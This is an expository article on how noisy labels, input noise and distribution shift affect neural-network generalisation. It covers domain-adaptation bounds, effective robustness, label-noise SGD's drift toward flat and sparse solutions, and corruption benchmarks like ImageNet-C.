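# Training neural networks on noisy, shifted and changing data: when it improves generalisation and when it harms it

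## What noisy, shifted and changing training data are, and how generalisation is measured

Generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on cases outside the examples it learned from. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's image classifiers and language models, learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The simplest theory assumes that these examples are correct and come from the same population as the cases the network will meet in use. Real collections often violate both assumptions because annotators make mistakes, hospitals use different scanners, and the text on the internet changes from year to year. Engineers also disturb training data on purpose, for instance by adding random grain to photographs, because this sometimes improves the network's performance on new cases, although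 it can also make it worse.

The usual training procedure is simple to describe. The network receives an input x, such as a photograph, and produces an answer. A loss function turns the mismatch between that answer and the correct one, y, into a number. The procedure averages this number over a small batch of examples, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to the next batch, usually passing over the whole data set many times. Over the full run it approximately minimises the average loss on the n training examples:

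(1/n) × (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n)

A low average error on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new cases, since a large network can memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore measure the error on a test set that they don't use in training. The difference between test error and training error is called the generalisation gap.

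A smaller gap between training and test error does not imply a lower test error. Suppose network A makes no errors on its training set and errs on 8% of test cases, while network B errs on 10% of its training set and 11% of test cases. B has the smaller gap (1 point against 8), but A makes fewer mistakes on new cases. This distinction matters for noisy data because noise makes a training set harder to fit, which can shrink the gap without lowering test error. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) states that its results concern the error and not the gap. That is the more useful convention, because people who rely on a model are affected by its errors on new cases.

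### Six disturbances

"Noise" is a loose word for several things that act on learning in different ways.

| Disturbance | What goes wrong or varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input noise | The input, differently at each use | A photograph carries a new pattern of random grain at every pass |
| Fixed wrong labels | The answer attached to an example, in the same way throughout | A picture of a cat carries the label "dog" at every pass |
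| Wrong rewards | The score for a model's own output | A checking program gives full marks to a false solution of a maths problem |
| Examples from another source | The population behind part of the data | Photographs from the large ImageNet collection join CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes |
| Varied environments | The world in which an agent practises | A simulated robot meets a different floor friction in each episode |
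| Change over time | The population, while learning goes on | A classifier trains first on laptops of 1992 and later on laptops of 2022 |

A network can memorise fixed noise, such as a wrong label that stays the same throughout training, but not fresh noise, such as random grain that changes at every pass through the data. Large networks often fit every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones, a condition called interpolation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this condition deliberately in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below five, flipped a share of the labels at random, and trained a small network until it made no training errors.

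Wrong rewards occur in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers or actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Because the model is rewarded for its own behaviour, a wrong reward influences which data it produces next.

### Shift in the inputs, the answers and the relation between them

A distribution here means the range of possible cases and how often each occurs. The target distribution is the one on which the model will be judged. Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the reference distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. The choice of reference varies between papers. De Silva and colleagues use the target distribution, so their OOD data are part of the training set, while most robustness studies use the training distribution and apply the term OOD to unfamiliar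 test data.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines distribution shift generally as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and answers in training and in testing. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that has learned from the mail of a group of existing users and now has to serve a new user, for whom the joint distribution may differ.

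If the new user receives mail on other subjects but everyone agrees on what counts as spam, only the inputs have shifted. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of x changes but the probability of each answer given x does not. If the new user receives far more spam, the frequency of the answers has shifted. If the new user regards as spam the newsletters that the others want to read, the relation between input and answer has shifted. The old newsletter labels are then wrong for this user, and more data labelled the old way cannot correct this.

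Covariate shift leaves the best possible classifier unchanged. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains that minimising the average training loss can still give a biased result, because the average no longer reflects the inputs seen at test time. The network may do poorly on cases that were rare in training, even if it does well on common ones.

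In practice, different kinds of shift occur together. Medical imaging has acquisition shift, when a hospital changes its imaging equipment, and prevalence shift, when a disease becomes more or less common among patients. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method for telling them apart. With 1,000 test images, the method recognised a mixture of the two every time on one data set, but 77% and 79% of the time on two others.

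### The case for matching the target

The default expectation is that training data should resemble the target distribution as closely as possible. On this view, street scenes from California are only a substitute for scenes from New York if the goal is to detect pedestrians in New York. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* and note that most research on distribution shift tries to limit its harm.

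Ben-David and colleagues gave the expectation its best-known mathematical form. For a classifier that chooses between two answers, and leaving out a correction for finite samples, their bound is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source is the distribution that supplied the training data. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the model family achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, so training on the source is a poor plan. The divergence measures how much classifiers' behaviour can differ between the two distributions. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs.

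The proof compares the trained classifier h with the best joint classifier h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

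An attractive feature is that the divergence needs no labels. One can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than guessing, the two populations look alike to models of that family. (Finding the best such classifier exactly is computationally intractable for most families, so in practice the estimate is rough.)

The bound sets only an upper limit on target error, so a high value does not show that shift did any damage. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 20 points and λ is 2%, the bound guarantees a target error of no more than 27%, but the true error might be 4%. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that theory of this type rarely guarantees high accuracy on the target. Other bounds separate the sources of error more clearly. One in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, has separate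 terms for the error from learning from a finite sample, the change in the relation between inputs and answers, and the change in the inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also includes the last two in a single bound and gives ways to estimate both from data.

De Silva and colleagues read Ben-David and colleagues as advising against training on examples that are out of distribution relative to the target. That reading seems to me too strong, because the second half of Ben-David and colleagues' paper is about combining source and target data. There the learner minimises α × target error + (1 − α) × source error, and the penalty for using source data is at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ). When target examples are scarce, the benefit of a larger sample can outweigh some of that penalty. The best α gives a guarantee at least as good as the one from target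 data alone.

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that an efficient learner can learn some families of functions of yes-or-no inputs from one training distribution, but not when the training distribution is the same as the test distribution. Medvedev and colleagues likewise argue that training on a well-chosen distribution can give better results than training on the same number of examples from the target distribution. Although these results concern idealised problems, they show that matching the training and test distributions is not always best, even if it is a sensible starting assumption.

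### Better on which test, and at what cost

A claim that a network generalises better is meaningful only if it specifies the test data. For example, a network trained on blurred photographs can be tested on sharp photographs, on photographs with the same blur, or on photographs with fog, which it has never seen. Training on blurred photographs may improve its accuracy on the blurred test and reduce it on the sharp one, and neither result is enough to predict its accuracy on photographs with fog.

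The best achievable score depends on whether the test labels are clean or noisy. If a random 10% of the yes-or-no labels in the test set are flipped, a classifier that always gives the true answer will appear to be wrong 10% of the time, whereas a clean test set would show no errors. Accuracy against noisy labels and accuracy against clean labels are therefore different measures, even for models trained on identical data.

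To isolate the effect of where training data come from, a comparison must also use equal numbers of examples. De Silva and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and added ImageNet photographs of the same classes to the training set. Error on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as they added more, but it fell faster when they added the same number of CIFAR-10 images instead. A comparison with no extra images would have shown that the ImageNet photographs helped, but not that they helped less than CIFAR-10 images.

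Comparisons of training data also need to fix the amount of computation. Doubling the data set while keeping the number of passes the same doubles the number of training steps, and any gain may come from the extra steps. A comparison that leaves computation open also cannot detect when data helps by saving computation, which Medvedev and colleagues illustrate with parity functions. A parity function multiplies together a hidden selection of inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. When the inputs are fair coin flips, a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the selection, even if some labels are wrong, but researchers widely conjecture that no fast algorithm can find it. If the coins are biased in the training data, the hidden inputs correlate with the function's output more strongly than the others do, so a simple program can identify them, and the solution still works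 on fair coins. Because the biased examples help by saving computation, they would be much less useful to a learner with unlimited computing time.

Tuning also counts towards the budget. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) criticised papers on training for unseen distributions for using different data sets, network designs and rules for choosing the final model. They built a common testbed with seven data sets to compare methods under the same conditions. Ordinary training, carefully done, performed as well as the best specialised methods of the time.

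### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

The Ben-David bound allows a wide range of results on a shifted test, but measured results are often much more orderly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on its training distribution (ID) against its accuracy on a shifted one (OOD), using a probit scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of data sets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

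For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to recreate its test set, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation (R² = 0.995). For satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and OOD test images from 2016 to 2018, R² was still 0.984. Models typically lost accuracy under shift, so the lines generally did not coincide with the diagonal on which both accuracies are equal, but the size of the loss was predictable. Training for longer, or on more examples from the same distribution, moved a model up along the line.

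The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy has exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 test images with plain Gaussian noise added, R² was 0.44, and it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance (pattern of variation across pixels) as the images. Sanyal and colleagues found that the correlation can even turn negative when networks fit wrong labels exactly.

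Where the line does hold, it complicates any claim that a training method makes a model robust. A method that merely raises ID accuracy will raise OOD accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a measure that removes this effect. Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts:

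ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the trend among models without any special robustness training. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points under shift, while the first loses 5. Suppose ordinary models with 80% on the standard test reach 70% under shift, and those with 90% reach 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4.

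A method can have a positive ρ and still lower accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line while lowering its accuracy both with and without the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, τ, the change in OOD accuracy when the method is applied to a given model, and look for methods where both ρ and τ are positive. On a test that scores classifiers on the worst frame among near-identical video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness, for one standard network design, was −8.5 points, meaning that the training lowered accuracy under shift even though it made the drop smaller.

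## Why noise redrawn at every training step can act as regularisation

Regularisation is anything in training that favours simpler or more stable solutions. Engineers often regularise a network by adding to the loss a penalty on large weights. Noise redrawn at every step can have a similar effect without such a penalty. The network sees many slightly different versions of each example, so training favours weights that work well on average over all of them.

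### Noise on the inputs

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write its prediction as w·x, and suppose that training adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance s² to every input, with a new draw at each use. If ε stands for these random numbers, the squared error on one example is

(w·x + w·ε − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

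Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because ε has mean zero, and turns the last term into s² times the sum of the squared weights. The expected loss is therefore

loss on clean inputs + s² × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Minimising this sum is ridge regression, a standard regularisation method in statistics. The argument requires the noise to be redrawn at every step. If each example kept one fixed draw, the middle term would not average out in a small data set, and a large model could fit the particular draws.

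Suppose the true rule is y = x, the single input x has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise added to it has variance 0.25. For the model wx, the expected squared loss is (w − 1)² + 0.25w², which is lowest at w = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Training on clean inputs gives w = 1.

| Training inputs | Fitted weight | Error on clean test inputs | Error on equally noisy test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
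| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.20 |

The smaller weight is correct for noisy inputs. A fifth of the variance of a noisy reading is noise (0.25 out of 1.25), so the best linear estimate of the true value is four fifths of the reading. On clean inputs, the smaller weight causes an error. More data does not remove this error, because the penalty stays at 0.25w² however many examples are averaged. With unlimited data, the noise therefore helps only on the noisy test.

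Input noise can also improve accuracy on clean inputs when there are few training examples. Training labels usually contain some error, and a model trained on little data fits that error too closely. Suppose each input x in the example is +1 or −1, and each training label is x plus a random error of variance 1. Without input noise, the weight fitted to n such examples varies around 1 with variance 1/n, which is also its average squared error on clean test cases. Input noise of variance 0.25 multiplies the weight by 0.8. This reduces the error due to variance to 0.64/n but adds the constant 0.04 from the table.

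With 5 examples, the noise lowers the average error from 0.20 to 0.168. With 9 examples it makes no difference, and with 100 it raises the error from 0.01 to 0.046. The best noise variance here is 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the useful amount of noise shrinks as the data set grows.

Noise also helps when a small data set leaves the weights poorly determined. If two inputs are almost equal in every training example and the labels match their common value, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) fit about equally well. On a clean test case with inputs 1.1 and 1.0, the first pair predicts 1.05 and the second predicts 2. Input noise of variance 0.25 adds 0.125 to the expected loss of the first pair and 45.25 to that of the second, so training with noise rules out the unstable solution.

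For a neural network f, the same calculation holds approximately if the noise is small. A small disturbance ε changes the output by about ε·∇f(x), where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input. The expected loss becomes approximately

loss on clean inputs + s² × (average squared length of ∇f(x))

The penalty thus discourages sensitivity to the network's inputs. Christopher Bishop published this result in 1995, in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. A more careful expansion contains another term of the same order, which multiplies the error f(x) − y by the network's second derivatives. This term is negligible near the minimum, where f(x) is close to the average label at x, so the errors cancel.

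The approximation is unreliable for strong noise, which moves inputs so far that the slope at the original point no longer predicts the change in output well. The penalty also applies only to the directions in which the noise varies. If the noise disturbs only the first input of a linear model, it adds s²w₁² to the loss and does not penalise the other weights. Training with random grain therefore does not automatically change a network's sensitivity to blur or fog, which researchers have to test separately.

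### Noise on the labels

Fresh noise on numerical labels does not change which weights minimise the average squared loss. If training adds a random δ with mean zero and variance σ² to the label y, the average of (f(x) − y − δ)² over δ is (f(x) − y)² + σ², and σ² does not depend on the weights. Any regularising effect must therefore come from the way the weights move during training.

The usual training procedure, described in the previous section, is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For one example with loss ½(f(x) − y − δ)², the step is

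new weights = old weights − η × (f(x) − y − δ) × ∇f

where ∇f now lists how fast the output changes with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Once a network fits every example exactly, ordinary SGD stops, because every error is zero. With fresh label noise the error is −δ, so each step still gives the weights a kick of size η × δ × ∇f.

A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly with many different settings of its weights. With D weights and n examples, these settings typically form a continuous surface of dimension D − n, like the floor of a valley in the loss. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2020 that label noise makes the weights drift along this floor towards places where the valley is wider. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains the mechanism, which has three steps.

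1. The kicks push the weights across the valley. They point along ∇f, the direction in which a training output changes, whereas moving along the floor leaves all training outputs as they are.
2. The slope of the walls pulls the weights back. If h is the curvature of the valley and r the distance from its floor, the loss is ½hr². Kicks and pull balance when r² averages about ησ²/2.
3. At a given distance r, the loss is lower where h is smaller. The slope therefore has a small component along the valley, equal to ½r² times the rate at which h changes. Kicks to the left and right cancel in r but not in r², so this component always points towards lower curvature.

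Multiplying the slope by the learning rate gives an average drift per step of η²σ²/4 times the rate of change of h, so covering a fixed distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is on the order of a million steps after the network has fitted its data.

With many weights, h becomes the sum of the curvatures in all directions. At a perfect fit, this sum equals the average squared length of ∇f over the training examples. *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks* (de Dios and Bruna, 2020) states the penalty of Blanc and colleagues in this form. Label noise therefore penalises sensitivity to the weights, rather than to the inputs as input noise does.

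### A model with two weights

The smallest example is a model with two weights, u and v, that outputs their product and is trained to fit the label 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly. The output changes at rate v when u moves and at rate u when v moves, so the curvature is u² + v². This is about 16.06 at (4, 0.25), 4.25 at (2, 0.5), and 2 at (1, 1), which is the minimum among perfect fits.

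Here one can follow the drift exactly. If e is the error on the noisy label, one step changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²)

The imbalance between the two weights shrinks at every step where the error is non-zero, whatever its sign, as long as the learning rate η times the error stays moderate. Without label noise, the error is zero once the model fits the data, so the weights stay at (4, 0.25). With label noise of variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance falls from 15.94 to 0.1 in about 50,000 steps, by which time the curvature is almost exactly 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, this would take about five million steps.

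The example also shows a weakness in the idea that flat solutions generalise better. The solution at (1, 1) is flatter than the one at (4, 0.25), but all these pairs have the same product, so the model makes the same predictions at both. Flatness can improve generalisation only if the flatter solutions also give better answers on new cases.

### From flat to sparse solutions

Lower curvature does change the predictions in a model with several inputs. Let the weight on input j be wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, and let every input be +1 or −1. For a given wⱼ, the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is 2|wⱼ|. The flattest perfect fit is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and minimising this sum tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

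Suppose a model has four inputs, the label always equals the first input, and there are three training examples: (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), all with label 1. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) fit these examples, and so do the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which have the smallest sum of squares. On the new case (1, −1, −1, 1), the first weights correctly predict 1, while the second predict 0. The lowest curvature is 2 for the first weights and 3 for the second, so drift towards flatter fits favours the correct rule.

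Li and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for labels that depend on only κ of d inputs. Each weight in their model is a difference of two squares, uⱼ² − vⱼ², which also leads to a penalty on absolute weights. SGD with label noise recovers the true rule from a number of examples proportional to κ × ln d. With κ fixed, going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles this number. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues earlier proved a bound that grows roughly as κ², for a narrower class of rules and with a learning rate that changes in three phases.

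Li and colleagues show that gradient descent without label noise needs on the order of d examples, where d is the number of inputs, if it starts in the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime. In this regime the starting weights are so large that tiny relative changes are enough to fit the data, and the model behaves like a linear model with fixed features. With n examples, its expected test loss is at least (1 − n/d) times the loss from always predicting zero. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the expected test loss is therefore at least 90% of the loss from always predicting zero.

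The assumptions are strong. The inputs are independent random numbers, either Gaussian or ±1, and the original labels contain no errors, so all the noise comes from the training procedure. The theorem also requires a learning rate below some unspecified threshold and a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

The kernel regime is also an unfavourable starting point for plain gradient descent. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) analyses a closely related model in which gradient descent finds sparse solutions if the initial weights are small enough. It shows that the random choice of examples in ordinary SGD has the same effect as starting gradient descent from smaller weights. The effective starting size falls exponentially with the training loss summed over the run, so slower convergence gives a sparser solution. Adding label noise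 increases this sum. Starting from very small weights can also give a sparse solution, but it makes training slow, so label noise is a useful alternative where the starting weights are large.

De Dios and Bruna extend the connection between label noise and sparsity to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and leave positive input unchanged. Such a unit computes the same function if its incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves. With the scaling that minimises the penalty, a unit's penalty is the size of its outgoing weight times its root-mean-square activity on the training data. Under a mild condition on the data, the perfect fits to the training data with the lowest total penalty need only a finite number of distinct units, even in an infinitely wide network. This result does not prove that training finds these fits.

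The result depends on where the noise enters. De Dios and Bruna note that noise added directly to the weights favours non-sparse solutions that spread over a continuum of units. Li and colleagues find that noise of equal strength in all weight directions makes the weights wander randomly along the valley floor while also drifting in a way that lowers a different measure of curvature. Label noise produces the steady drift described above because it pushes the weights hardest in the directions where the loss curves most.

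### Evidence from image classifiers

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, treat a much wider class of models. They prove that label-noise SGD, started near a perfect fit, comes close to a point where the following sum has almost no slope:

training loss + λ × R, with λ = ησ²/B

Here B is the number of examples in a batch. R is a quarter of the total curvature when the learning rate η is small, and depends more heavily on the largest curvatures when η is high. Higher learning rates, stronger noise and smaller batches all strengthen the regularisation. Blanc and colleagues had proved only a local version, in which the weights travel a distance proportional to η^0.4, too short to affect the predictions when η is small. The newer theorem covers a long path, but that path may end at a point with zero slope that is not the flattest perfect fit.

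To test the theory, Damian and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from two deliberately poor starting points. Both fitted the training set perfectly. The first came from gradient descent on the full training set at every step and had 76% test accuracy. The second came from training the network to memorise random labels and then training it on the true ones, and had 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD could not leave either point. When they flipped each label with probability 0.2 every time it was used, test accuracy rose as the network moved to flatter solutions. From the 76% start, the network matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random initial weights, and from the 48% start it came within 1% of that level.

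This is good evidence that the drift occurs in a real network and can repair a bad solution. It is weaker evidence that label noise improves normal training, because the repaired networks only matched those trained with ordinary SGD.

Flipping class labels at random also limits the network's confidence, which noise in numerical labels does not do. In a yes-or-no problem with the usual logarithmic loss, a network trained on clean labels can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident in answers that are already correct. If each label is flipped with probability 0.2 during training, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the original label a probability of 80%. A gain in accuracy could therefore come from either this limit on confidence or the drift that the noise also causes.

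In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes and flipped labels with probability 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. Label noise raised test accuracy by around 1.5% compared with ordinary SGD. The resulting networks were also sparser, in that they kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed the same share of their weights. Neither version used weight decay (a direct penalty on large weights) or momentum (a running average of past steps), two common additions to SGD, so the experiment doesn't show how much label noise adds to a well-tuned training recipe.

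### How two trainable layers respond

Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers a network with two layers of trainable weights and no non-linear units. Each hidden unit has a list of incoming weights and one outgoing weight. The incoming weights start with a total length of about 1, while the outgoing weight starts much smaller, on the order of 1/√m in a network with m units. These weights resemble the unbalanced pair (4, 0.25), and a similar identity governs how they change. Label noise makes the outgoing weight swing back and forth, and the incoming weights lose some length with nearly every swing.

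In the first phase of training, this shrinking moves the network out of the lazy regime. The time required is proportional to 1/(σ²η²), so it depends on the learning rate in the same way as the drift along the valley, and it is shorter in wider networks. In the second phase, the small weights turn towards the true rule's direction and then grow until they fit it.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the two phases separately rather than following one run through both. They prove the escape from the lazy regime for label-noise SGD itself, but to show that the weights become very small, they replace the outgoing weights with a simple random process that jumps between three values. They analyse the second phase using plain gradient descent, starting from weights that are already small. The theory also assumes numerical labels, a very small learning rate and a very wide network, and they leave non-linear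 units and classification to future work.

Their simulations of the complete procedure show both phases. When they switched the noise on and off every 5,000 steps, the incoming weights shrank only while it was on. They also trained WideResNets, a family of non-linear image classifiers, on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, the loss curves closely followed those of a linear approximation to the network, as expected in the lazy regime. With label noise, the curves departed from the approximation and the first-layer weights shrank. They used so few images because the computing resources needed for the linear approximation grow with the square of the number of images. The test supports the proposed mechanism in a non-linear network, but it is too small to show a benefit for generalisation.

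### When the noise is too strong

Stronger label noise speeds up the drift, but it also pulls the weights away from the correct fit. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion calculate both effects in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (2022), using a linear model whose weights are squares and therefore cannot be negative. They show that label noise acts like the Lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to the squared error. The strength of the penalty is the learning rate times the variance of the label noise, divided by the number of examples.

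If the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the penalty shrinks each weight by q/2, stopping at zero. At q = 0.1, true weights of 1 and 0.2 become 0.95 and 0.15, so the model still uses the right inputs. At q = 0.4 the smaller weight becomes zero, and at q = 2 both are zero.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved what happens at the two ends of this range. When the noise is weak relative to the smallest true weight, training removes the irrelevant inputs, and the remaining weights fluctuate around their Lasso values by an amount proportional to √q. When the noise is strong relative to the largest true weight, all weights shrink exponentially fast and the model eventually predicts zero for every input. They also ran a simulation with 40 examples and 100 inputs, 4 of them relevant, using a learning rate of 0.1 and label noise of variance 0.001. Gradient descent and SGD both failed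 to find the true weights without label noise, but came within about 0.0016 of them when it was added.

Even moderate noise prevents the weights from settling completely, because it keeps perturbing them for as long as it is present. Pesme and colleagues allow the strength of the noise to vary during training, so the noise can be reduced towards the end. They warn that too much label noise can make the error on new cases fall much more slowly, or stop the weights from converging at all.

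## Whether training on one kind of corruption protects against others

Blur, fog, compression and other disturbances degrade real photographs, so a training method that protects only against random noise has limited value. To find out how far protection extends, researchers train networks on some corruptions and test them on others.

### How corruption tests work

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation images altered by 15 computer-generated corruptions, each with five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. A smaller version, CIFAR-10-C, applies the same method to CIFAR-10.

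Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (network's error, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's error, summed over five severities)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, in percent, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. ResNet-50 scores 105 on a relative version of the measure, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. It therefore makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption adds slightly more to its error.

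Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning instead.

### Networks trained on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. Each network saw one kind of distortion in training, at randomly chosen strengths. The researchers also tested people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

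The networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they had trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, which adds a random number to every pixel. Training on uniform noise was equally useless against salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look similar to people.

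Training on a wider mix of distortions did not protect networks against unfamiliar noise. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. They did well on all the distortions they had seen, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where a specialised network scored above 70%. Networks trained on uniform noise and one other distortion did better on a few unfamiliar distortions, but they had trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and the longer training may account for most of the gain.

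The uniform-noise test was severe because the images were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast. Transfer between similar-looking distortions can therefore fail completely, but these results don't show that it always does.

### Gaussian noise and the role of fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found much more transfer with milder noise. They added fresh Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and varied its strength at random, up to a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities, and includes adversarial training and AutoAugment, which come up below.

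| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise (coloured salt-and-pepper) | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
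| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise by 29 points but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 points on changed contrast. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.2% on shot noise and fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog.

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern by the frequencies that make up an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as edges and texture. Low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in natural photographs. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides fine detail but leaves broad shapes visible.

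In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, training noise of variance s² multiplies the weight on an input of variance v by v/(v + s²), as the ridge calculation in the previous section shows. With s² = 1, a low-frequency input of variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight, but a high-frequency input of variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. If a deep network responds in a similar way, it will rely less on fine detail. This helps against noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but hurts against fog and changes of contrast, which mainly affect low ones.

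To test this account, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. In another test, they filtered out high frequencies before the images reached a network. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog, so removing fine detail reproduces part of the effect of noise training.

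Fine detail also helps networks classify clean images. ImageNet networks that received only high frequencies reached more than 50% accuracy, although people could barely see anything in the pictures. A network that learns to ignore such detail loses useful information, which is consistent with the drop in clean accuracy from 96.3% to 93.7%.

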